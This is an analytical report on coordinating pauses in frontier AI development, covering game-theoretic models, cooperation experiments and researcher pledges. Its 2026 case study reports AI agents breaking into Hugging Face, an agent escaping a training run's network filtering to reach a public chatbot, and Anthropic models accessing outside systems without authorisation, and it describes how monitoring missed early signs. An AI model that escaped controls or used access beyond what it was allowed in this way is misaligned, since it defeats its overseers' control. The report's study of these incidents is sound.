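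Alaga and Schuett compared voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. They preferred the shared auditor among the options that seemed achievable. It would test every developer's models, tell the other developers if one failed, and decide when work could resume. They warned that a developer could break a contract and pay the fine, and that even one developer outside a voluntary scheme might cause severe harm. If several auditors used different tests, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

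Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to stop developing products may look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even clearly beneficial cooperation. Alaga and Schuett thought separate contracts between each developer and a third party would probably avoid the problem, but they left the legal question to specialists.

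### A conditional pledge for researchers

In May 2026, the LessWrong post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge for employees instead of companies. A researcher would promise to stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading lab signed the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The post cites the biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules.

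The proposal covers seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would check that signatories worked at one of these labs and keep signatories' names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the lab. The post does not specify N or K and suggests a survey to find out which version researchers would sign.

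By contrast, the 1,171 employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, according to Fortune. They did not promise to stop work, so the number of signatures is little evidence of how many would risk their jobs.

Requiring N signatures at every lab lets the staff of any one lab block the pledge. If each lab independently has an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven do is only 21%, while the chance that at least five do is 85%. The Chinese labs may be the hardest to include, because their employees could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. Signing is also risky for foreign researchers in the United States on some work visas, who have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs.

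The post argues that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that governments cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself. But a failed pledge could also hurt the organizers, because companies could cite the low participation as evidence that their researchers saw no need to stop.

### Keeping signatures secret until the trigger

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026), which is not about AI, analyses a contract to protect people who would be safe signing a controversial statement in a large group but might be punished in a small one. They sign in private, and an administrator publishes all the names together if enough people sign. Otherwise nobody learns who signed.

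In one of Cashman's examples, a fifth of the group will sign whatever the others do. He calls these people the vanguard. The cost of being named is 0.8 for someone who stands with the vanguard alone, and it falls steadily to 0 as everyone joins. Signing in private takes effort worth 0.06. His formulas give the least that an ordinary member must value speaking out before signing becomes worthwhile:

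| Arrangement | Value needed |
|---|---|
| Open letter | 0.40 |
| Secret until 60% sign | 0.40 |
| Secret until 70% sign | 0.31 |
| Secret until 80% sign | 0.34 |
| Secret until 90% sign | 0.53 |

With a 60% threshold, the published group may be too small to protect its members, while with a 90% threshold, publication is so unlikely that signing is rarely worth the effort and an open letter would do better. Secrecy also depends on the vanguard, the people who will sign in any case, because without them nobody can count on the contract reaching its threshold.

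The administrator must be very trustworthy. With a threshold of 70%, secrecy is an advantage only if signatories are more than 96% sure that the contract is not a trick to collect names for their employer. This is a serious problem for the researchers' pledge, because the post acknowledges having no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Even an honest website would alert employers to the campaign if it displayed a running total.

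Some signatories may also back out once the names are public. Suppose 100 people must stand by the statement to protect one another, 20 signatories are certain to do so, and up to a fifth of the others might back out. The administrator should wait for 120 names. A pledge to stop work needs a larger margin than a letter does, because signatories give up more to keep it.

### Counting companies or computing power

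A pledge among companies needs a rule for counting participants. Suppose five developers have 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the computing power used for frontier AI. If the pledge took effect once three companies joined, the three smallest could trigger it with only 40% of the computing power, leaving the two largest free to race. Requiring two-thirds of the computing power would prevent that, but it would give the largest developer a veto, since the other four have only 65%. Lowering the threshold to 60% would remove the veto but allow the pause to start while the largest developer races.

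Whether that would be acceptable depends on where the danger comes from. In the five-developer example, each developer's pause helps by the same amount. If the danger depends only on the most advanced model, as in "Racing to Ruin", a pause without the leader may achieve very little, although in Gan's model of three laboratories one lab's restraint makes its rivals slow down too. If the leader is essential, the pledge should name the developers that must join and let any others make up the rest of the count. Each named developer could demand concessions for joining, as Canada and Japan did.

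The length of the pause also affects who must join. A commenter on the researchers' pledge estimated that followers such as xAI were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff. A one-month pause might not need them. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols measured countries' shares in a fixed past year, so countries couldn't change their weight after the negotiations. AI developers would need a much more recent date, because a company can build a large data centre and join the leaders within a year or two.

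### When a member leaves

The Montreal and Kyoto triggers determined only when the treaties took effect. A pause pledge also needs a rule for what happens if membership later falls below the trigger. Suppose three of the five developers have joined and one then leaves. If the pledge continues, the developer that leaves gets 2 instead of 0.5, and the two that remain get −0.5 each. If the pledge lapses, the developer that leaves gets 0, so it does better by staying.

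Members beyond the minimum would keep the pause in force if one developer left, but that also makes leaving more tempting. If all five developers join a pledge that lapses only if membership falls below three, any one of them can leave and get a payoff of 4 instead of 2.5. A deposit of more than 1.5, which a developer forfeits by leaving, would remove that temptation.

With deposits in place, developers could require more members to start the pause than to keep it going. Requiring all five at the start would leave no outsiders, and letting the pause continue with three would protect it from an unexpected departure. One refusal could still prevent the pause from starting. The developers could agree to start with four if the fifth had not signed by a certain date, but a company that knew about this rule could wait until then and let the other four pause without it.

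## Laboratory experiments on conditional cooperation

A developer that joins a conditional pledge is betting that its rivals will match its restraint and keep doing so. Economists and psychologists have studied how often people match each other's cooperation, mostly by having students play simple games for money. In these games people cooperate far more than purely selfish players would, but many stop when others give less than they do.

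### How closely people match each other

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or invest in a joint project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member for each token invested. Investing a token lost its owner a net 0.6 tokens but brought the group 1.6. The game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. If all four invest everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody invests, each keeps 20. Someone who invests nothing while the other three invest everything gets 44, and someone who invests everything while the others invest nothing gets 8.

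Each student filled in a table showing how much they would invest for every possible average investment by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to invest the amount given in their table, so the answers had consequences. Nobody could gain by building a reputation, because the students played only once.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who wrote zero in every row. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly. When conditional cooperators did not match the others exactly, they usually gave less, and only 12% of their entries were above the others' average.

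Larger samples give similar proportions. In 2010 Fischbacher and Gächter repeated the exercise with 140 students and classified 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders. In 2018 Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 such studies, with about 7,000 participants, and found roughly 60% conditional cooperators and 20% free riders.

### Why cooperation decays

When people play the game repeatedly, they usually begin by investing 40% to 60% of their tokens, but their contributions fall quickly, according to *Nudge for (the Public) Good*. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this happens because conditional cooperators react to free riders and to each other, as each gives slightly less than the people they are matching.

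Suppose that each conditional cooperator starts with 10 tokens and then invests a fixed proportion of what the other three invested on average in the previous round. Their investments would develop as follows:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who give 90% of the others' average | 10 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Three who match exactly and one free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
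| Three who give 90% and one free rider | 10 | 6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

One free rider ruins cooperation within a few rounds, even though the other three would have continued. But cooperation also declines in the second row, where there are no free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) ran simulations using the preferences their students had reported, and also attributed the decline mainly to people's wish to give a little less than others.

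Pacing could decay in this way if each developer went slightly faster than it believed its rivals were going. A fixed speed limit would help, because developers would compare themselves with the limit rather than with each other. A full pause leaves less room for developers to match each other's restraint only partially, but a single free rider can still end it.

### Coordination in small and large groups

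In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which nobody could gain by free riding. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7, and each student earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each student earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A student who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. This is an assurance game in which every student prefers that all choose 7.

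Of the 107 students, 31% chose 7 in the first round. By the tenth, 72% chose 1. When students played in fixed pairs, however, most pairs settled on 7. The payoffs help to explain the difference. If a player considers only 1 and 7, choosing 7 is worthwhile when there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose 7. In a pair, the player needs to be only 50% sure of the other person. If the others choose independently, a player in a group of five must be 84% sure of each of them, and a player in a group of 15 must be 95% sure.

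Groups can sometimes avoid the problem by growing slowly. Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that groups that started with 12 members almost always did badly. Some groups that started as pairs and gradually added members who had seen the earlier rounds kept choosing high numbers, even at 12. By analogy, two labs that established a pause and then admitted others might do better than seven that tried to start together, as long as the two could tolerate waiting.

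Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found in 2007 that groups of nine coordinated much better in this game when players could first announce their intended choices. But Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies to AI companies and not to these students, because a student who chooses 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, so T equals P.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and his colleagues added the threat of a shared loss. Students in groups of six received €40 each, and each group had ten rounds to raise €120, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes. Each student could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, everyone kept the money they had left. If it failed, they lost all that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the experiment.

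A student who gave a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each student would keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. So only the 90% version gave the group a clear reason to pay. Five of ten groups reached the target in that version, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

Danger therefore made people cooperate, as the models predict, but half the groups still failed when success was worth five times as much to them as giving nothing. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most of the failed groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst way to fail, because they had already contributed nearly all the money needed to prevent the loss.

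The students knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid disaster. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know this. Their 400 participants played in groups of ten and could propose a group target and pledge contributions before deciding what to give. Most groups reached the threshold for avoiding disaster when it was certain, even if the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain. Players then proposed ambitious targets, pledged less than those targets required, and gave less than they had pledged.

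Uncertainty about the threshold can remove the incentive to contribute even when uncertainty about the size of the loss does not. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten people €15, and each contribution costs €1. If the group knows that 150 contributions will prevent the disaster, whoever makes the last one spends €1 to save €15. That contribution is still worthwhile if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more contribution within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. This is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the giver, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma.

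Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2014 that cooperation often recovered when the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. In the example, the range would have to be less than 15 contributions wide. AI developers face a much wider range, since nobody knows which level of capability would be catastrophic. The experiments suggest that developers could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, but they need to agree on where to stop. A failed safety test could provide that stopping point if developers believe the danger begins close to where a model fails.

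### Promises and vague promises

Daniel Balliet's 2010 review of experiments on social dilemmas found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect, and that talking face to face worked better than written messages. In another game about a shared risk, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped cooperative players keep cooperating after a bad start but did not sway genuine free riders.

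Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg examined promises more directly in 2006. Player A could refuse to deal with player B, and then each got $5. If A agreed, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 44% of the Bs chose the cooperative option. That rose to 67% when B could first send A a written message. The share of As who agreed to deal also rose, from 56% to 74%. Promises made in the messages were not enforceable, and a B who broke one gained $4.

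Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. Christoph Vanberg's 2008 experiment suggested instead that people care about keeping their own word. He gave some participants a new partner after they had exchanged messages. Participants were much more willing to keep their own promises than to honour one that someone else had made to their new partner. A chief executive may therefore feel less bound by a predecessor's promise to pause.

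The British television show *Golden Balls* provides evidence about conditional promises at much higher stakes. Two contestants discussed a jackpot and then secretly chose to split or steal it. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that contestant got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler found in 2012 that about half the contestants chose to split, although the average jackpot was more than $20,000. They found little evidence that contestants were more likely to split when their opponent seemed likely to split.

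Van den Assem and van Dolder returned to the show in 2019 with Uyanga Turmunkh to study what the contestants had said. Those who made conditional or implied promises were less likely to split than those who said plainly that they would. The researchers suggested that people who intend to steal dislike telling an outright lie, so they choose words they can later defend as true.

This is a reason not to treat "I think so" or "we would if they did" as strong evidence of good intentions. But a condition had little practical use on the show, because contestants chose at the same time and could not respond to each other. A developer has a better reason to include one, because it could lose the race by pausing alone.

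### Punishment and repeated play

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that players punished free riders heavily even when punishing cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more heavily others punished them.

In a later experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter had 240 students play in groups whose members changed every round. A student could spend one unit to take three from another. About 84% did so at least once, and investments rose over time instead of falling. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities. In some cities, players also punished generous contributors, and cooperation improved much less.

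These fines harmed only the person fined, whereas a developer that punishes a rival by racing again endangers everyone, including itself. The experiments are therefore better evidence for fines and forfeited deposits than for the threats of renewed racing in "Cooperating against Catastrophe".

In 2011, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette tested threats of that kind by having 266 students in New York play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. They varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. The table covers the versions with a 75% chance of another round. Its middle columns give the minimum chance at which the grim trigger works, first if each player is sure the other will use it, and then if each thinks the other is equally likely to use it or to defect from the start.

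| Reward, R | Chance needed with full trust | Chance needed with 50% trust | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 82% | About 20% |
| 40 | 40% | 61% | About 59% |
| 48 | 8% | 39% | About 76% |

In the first row, cooperation is an equilibrium, but few students cooperated. They cooperated much more often when doing so was worthwhile despite serious doubts about the other player. This gap widened with experience, since students who had played many games cooperated less when the conditions were poor. A pause that only just satisfies the theory's condition would therefore probably fail.

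Cooperation can survive false alarms. In a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and the other player could not tell whether a defection was deliberate. Many players overlooked a single defection and returned to cooperation after a punishment, and these strategies earned high payoffs when the gains from cooperation were large.

### People playing an AI race

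*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* set its game among technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately.

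Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, or the two players shared it if they were level. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no such risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the companies that had been careful.

The next table gives the average payoffs, in the experiment's currency, for players who make the same choice in every round of a race of average length. The choice Safe represents pausing.

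| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn more than eight times as much as two who never did, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Part of the reason is that a small breach is so profitable. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize at a risk of only 10%, and their expected earnings would rise from 59 to 99. A small breach is also profitable in Gan's model of three laboratories.

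The experiment did not support the researchers' predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, would matter. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In the most detailed analyses, players who were behind after both had played Safe chose Unsafe more often, but the result was only just significant in one version and not significant in another. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

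Players could not talk, sign a pledge or fine each other, so the experiment shows how easily one side's risk-taking spreads to the other without an agreement, but not how much a promise would help.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

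These percentages are weak evidence of how an AI adviser would handle a real pause. In races of three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was leading, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if its executive was described as very cautious and 63% of the time if the executive was described as very fond of risk. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. People varied more than any of the seven models, so a simulation that uses one model for every company would miss the mixture of cooperators and free riders that the outcome depends on.

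### Simulation games with teams

Intelligence Rising is a board game in which teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and AI companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that there are usually four teams and that a game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, said attempts to make it much shorter had not worked.

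Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that teams competed for researchers, computing power and data, and that races between teams were destabilising. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. The facilitators became more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war.

The AI Futures Project runs similar exercises. One participant described two games that differed in which country was most alarmed. The players secured a pause and humanity did well when the United States led the effort. The pause failed when China led it, because China had less computing power and little to offer the United States, which was ahead and unconcerned. This supports the view that an offer to pause is more powerful when it comes from the country that is ahead.

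Such games allow threats, secrecy and bargaining that laboratory experiments leave out. But they have no control group, their players rarely have money at stake, and the designers decide how dangerous the technology is. Comparing two games with different outcomes can suggest why the outcomes differed but can't establish it.

### From students to developers

AI developers have some advantages over the students in these experiments. There are few of them, their leaders know each other, and they can talk for months before they commit. Small groups did much better in the experiment by Van Huyck and his colleagues, and communication helps in most games. Developers can also write contracts, which the students could not do.

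AI developers have much worse information than the players did. In most of the experiments, players learned what the others had done after every round, while a developer may not know for months that a rival has resumed training. The dangerous threshold is also unknown, and that kind of uncertainty was enough to undermine cooperation among Barrett and Dannenberg's players. *Golden Balls* shows that many people still cooperate when thousands of pounds are at stake, but no experiment can reproduce stakes like the lead in AI or human extinction.

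Most of the experiments studied individuals, but companies act as groups. In 2003 Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups were considerably more competitive towards each other than individuals were. The difference may not last, since John Kagel and Peter McGee reported in 2016 that teams of two began a repeated prisoner's dilemma by cooperating less than individuals but soon cooperated more. Judging by their conversations, the teams had worked out the gains from cooperation and expected their opponents to do the same. Developers that deal with each other repeatedly may behave more like these teams than like groups that meet once, unless they expect someone to win the race soon.

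Groups may also choose tough people to speak for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) returned to the shared-catastrophe game with elected representatives. Eighteen players formed six "countries" of three (Milinski 2015, *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*) and could replace their representatives between games. They tended to elect selfish players, who gave less than their share and relied on the others to make up the difference, which the fairer representatives nearly did. Others can make up a shortfall when anybody's money counts towards the target, but if one AI developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, its rivals can't make up for its refusal to pause.

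## Companies that do not act as one rational player

The models so far treat each company as a single player with one ranking of T, R, P and S. In practice, a chief executive announces a promise to pause, a board may have to approve it, and researchers have to stop work to carry it out. These people may disagree about whether to pause.

### Three ways to explain a decision

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, each with a different model. The rational actor model treats a government as one person who chooses the best way to reach their goals. The organisational model treats government actions as the output of large organisations following their routines. For example, Soviet crews left their missile sites in Cuba uncamouflaged, apparently because they built them as they did at home, where nobody needed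 to hide them. In the bargaining model, officials with different jobs and interests bargain over policy, and the result may be one that none of them would have chosen.

Someone using the rational actor model would judge a promise to pause by the company's payoffs, as in the two-by-two games, while someone using the organisational model would look for the procedure that carries it out. To keep a conditional promise, a company needs staff who find out whether rivals have stopped, a standard of proof, and a list of computing jobs to shut down. Without these, it may fail to pause when its rivals do, even if it made the promise sincerely.

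In the bargaining model, a promise lasts only as long as the coalition that supports it. Suppose five executives vote on whether to match a rival's pause. With the earlier payoff of −100 for catastrophe, each wants to match the pause if they put the risk above 20%. Their estimates are 5%, 10%, 25%, 30% and 40%, so they vote three to two to pause. If the two most worried executives resign, the remaining three vote two to one to race. The resignations move the company from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma, although no executive has changed their estimate of the risk.

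A divided company may not have a consistent ranking of its options. Suppose that commercial staff like racing best, then pacing, then pausing, while researchers like pacing best, then pausing, then racing. Safety staff want to pause, but would rather race than pace because they think a half-measure gives up the lead for little extra safety. If each group has one vote, racing beats pacing, pacing beats pausing, and pausing beats racing. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No set of payoffs for the company can represent these majority preferences, and the outcome may depend on the order in which the groups vote on the options.

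### Leaders who must win agreement at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with each other and with the people at home who must approve the result. He used the term "win-set" for the agreements that a leader could get approved. Two leaders can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose one company's board would accept a joint pause of up to four months, while a rival's board thinks anything under three months is not worth the disruption. They can agree on a pause of three to four months. If investors push the first board's limit down to two, no deal is possible, even if both chief executives want one. Investors do apply this kind of pressure. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings,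 although another investor called the warnings credible.

Putnam distinguished leaders who break a deal on purpose from leaders who cannot get it approved, and called the second case involuntary defection. A rival that has already paused gets the same payoff, S, in both cases. In an earlier example, a developer should pause only if it thought its rival was more than 61% likely to pause too. If the developer is 90% sure that the rival's chief executive is sincere, but gives her only a 60% chance of persuading her company, the combined probability is 54%, so the developer should race.

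Internal division can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that the leaders could agree because a faction within each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for. A rival's offer to pause could strengthen the people inside a company who already want to pause.

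### OpenAI's stops in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In the same post, published on August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success).

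A broader halt followed in September, after an agent in a training run exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had stopped letting them use tools. The halt lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

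Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.

| Stop | What prompted it | What the company stopped | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capability | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | August 18 |
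| Anthropic, summer | Its own models' unauthorised access to outside systems during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some cybersecurity tests | September 1, after most training had resumed |
| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September 25 |

Both companies gave their own incidents as the reason, and neither said it was matching a rival. On August 14 Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Axios' headline, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), therefore described the events as a game of chicken. But OpenAI kept competing. Fortune (2026) reported that it continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, and on September 1 OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly.

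The stops at the two companies may have overlapped, which an outsider could mistake for cooperation, but the connection between them came from shared evidence. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found that its models had also broken into real companies' systems.

### A repair or a strategic pause

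A race model can explain a short halt if it includes what accidents cost the company itself. Suppose each week of training carries a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost the company 100. Repairs take two weeks and lower the chance to 0.5%, which saves an average of 1.5 a week, or 30 over the next 20 weeks of training. If each week of delay costs 5, the two-week halt costs 10, so the company should stop for repairs. This holds whatever its rivals do, as long as a week's delay costs less than 15.

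The same company would refuse to stop alone for six months, because it would lose about 130 and save only 30. A brief halt is therefore weak evidence that a company would join a long pause. A company that intended to race as soon as the repairs were finished would also halt, so the halt does not meet Spence's condition for a costly signal.

A repair also ends when the company has fixed the fault, while a strategic pause continues or ends according to what rivals do. Rivals therefore need to know about a strategic pause while they can still respond. OpenAI announced the September halt five days after it began and ended it six days later, which left rivals little time to join. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman talked to staff that month about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs, but the halt on September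 20 followed an escape, not an agreement.

Routines explain some of the details better than payoffs do. In May, engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. It then widened the monitoring and introduced a rule that staff should pause a flagged activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

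The rule covers only the flagged activity, so somebody had to decide to stop all training of the most capable models for 11 days. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This process doesn't show who argued for the halt or whether anyone opposed it.

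The bargaining model would explain OpenAI's pause by the influence of its staff. By August, the company had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other prominent safety figures. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, pausing was partly a way to keep people whom a rival could have hired. A profit-seeking company would count that as a benefit, so the rational actor model can accommodate this explanation, but finding it requires looking inside the company.

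### What employees disagree about

Company leaders supported the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, so it was not a revolt against them. Its signatories include Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours.

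The 1,171 signatories may have agreed on little beyond asking for the tools to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause." But Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in his personal comment that survival required coordinating to slow down. Signatories who can all support a broad statement would probably split over a contract that set the date and length of a pause.

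Nolan also quotes a commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who suggested that the statement had led to the summer's pauses. The statement cannot have caused OpenAI's first pause, which began right after the break-in, before the statement appeared, but it may have made the later pauses easier to defend inside the company.

By November the disagreement had sharpened. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

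The article shows that at least three positions have support, but not how many people hold each one, because its sources are anonymous and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Keeping models internal may appeal as a compromise because it avoids the dangers of release without stopping research. But Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping models internal could also be the worst of the three positions for a joint pause, because secret racing would take longer to detect.

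### Acting on evidence about rivals

OpenAI's stops support Irving's remark that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. OpenAI stopped after its monitors and audits produced evidence about its own systems, and even then it had missed the signs in May. Evidence that a rival has stopped training would usually be less clear, and the staff who saw it would have to convince people who wanted to keep going.

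Suppose five managers must all agree before a company changes course. If each is independently 95% likely to accept clear evidence, the company acts on it 77% of the time. If each is 60% likely to accept ambiguous evidence, the company acts on it only 8% of the time. Such a company will rarely start a pause because a rival seems to have stopped, but it will also rarely end one because of a rumour. False alarms should therefore end fewer pauses than they would if one nervous executive decided.

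The default therefore matters. At most companies, a run continues while people hesitate. In September OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and under such a rule hesitation would leave the run stopped. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that makes a pause easier to carry out, though somebody still has to order the halt before the system can cut off a job's model output, which it can do within 35 seconds of the order.

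### The case for treating a company as one player

Companies contain people who disagree, but in 1950 Armen Alchian argued that competition makes this less important than it seems, because companies that lose money disappear whatever their managers intended. The survivors then behave roughly as if they had set out to maximize profit. Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), similarly said that more senior employees are more worried about AI, but that companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, replacing the executives with more worried people might change little.

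Alchian's argument is weaker for frontier AI than for an ordinary market. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and investors have funded them through years of losses, so competition may not drive out a company that slows down for a few months. The argument applies most strongly to a long pause by a single company, which could lose customers, staff and the money for its next model.

Some companies come close to having a single decision-maker. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so his ranking of the outcomes is a reasonable guide to what the company will do. But formal power does not always bring control. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff were almost united in that dispute, whereas a long pause would probably divide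 them.

Many of the race models' predictions still hold when people within a company have different preferences. If everyone with influence over the decision would rather race while rivals pause than pause with them (T > R), an unenforced promise will fail however they settle their disagreements. Changes that push everyone in the same direction still have the expected effect. In the executives example, the three who remain after the resignations put the risk at 5%, 10% and 25%. If an accident raises each estimate by 15 percentage points, two of the three are above the 20% threshold, and the company will again match a rival's pause. Larger losses from delay make the company less likely to match a pause. Monitoring still helps because it gives the people who want to keep a promise evidence to use against those who don't.

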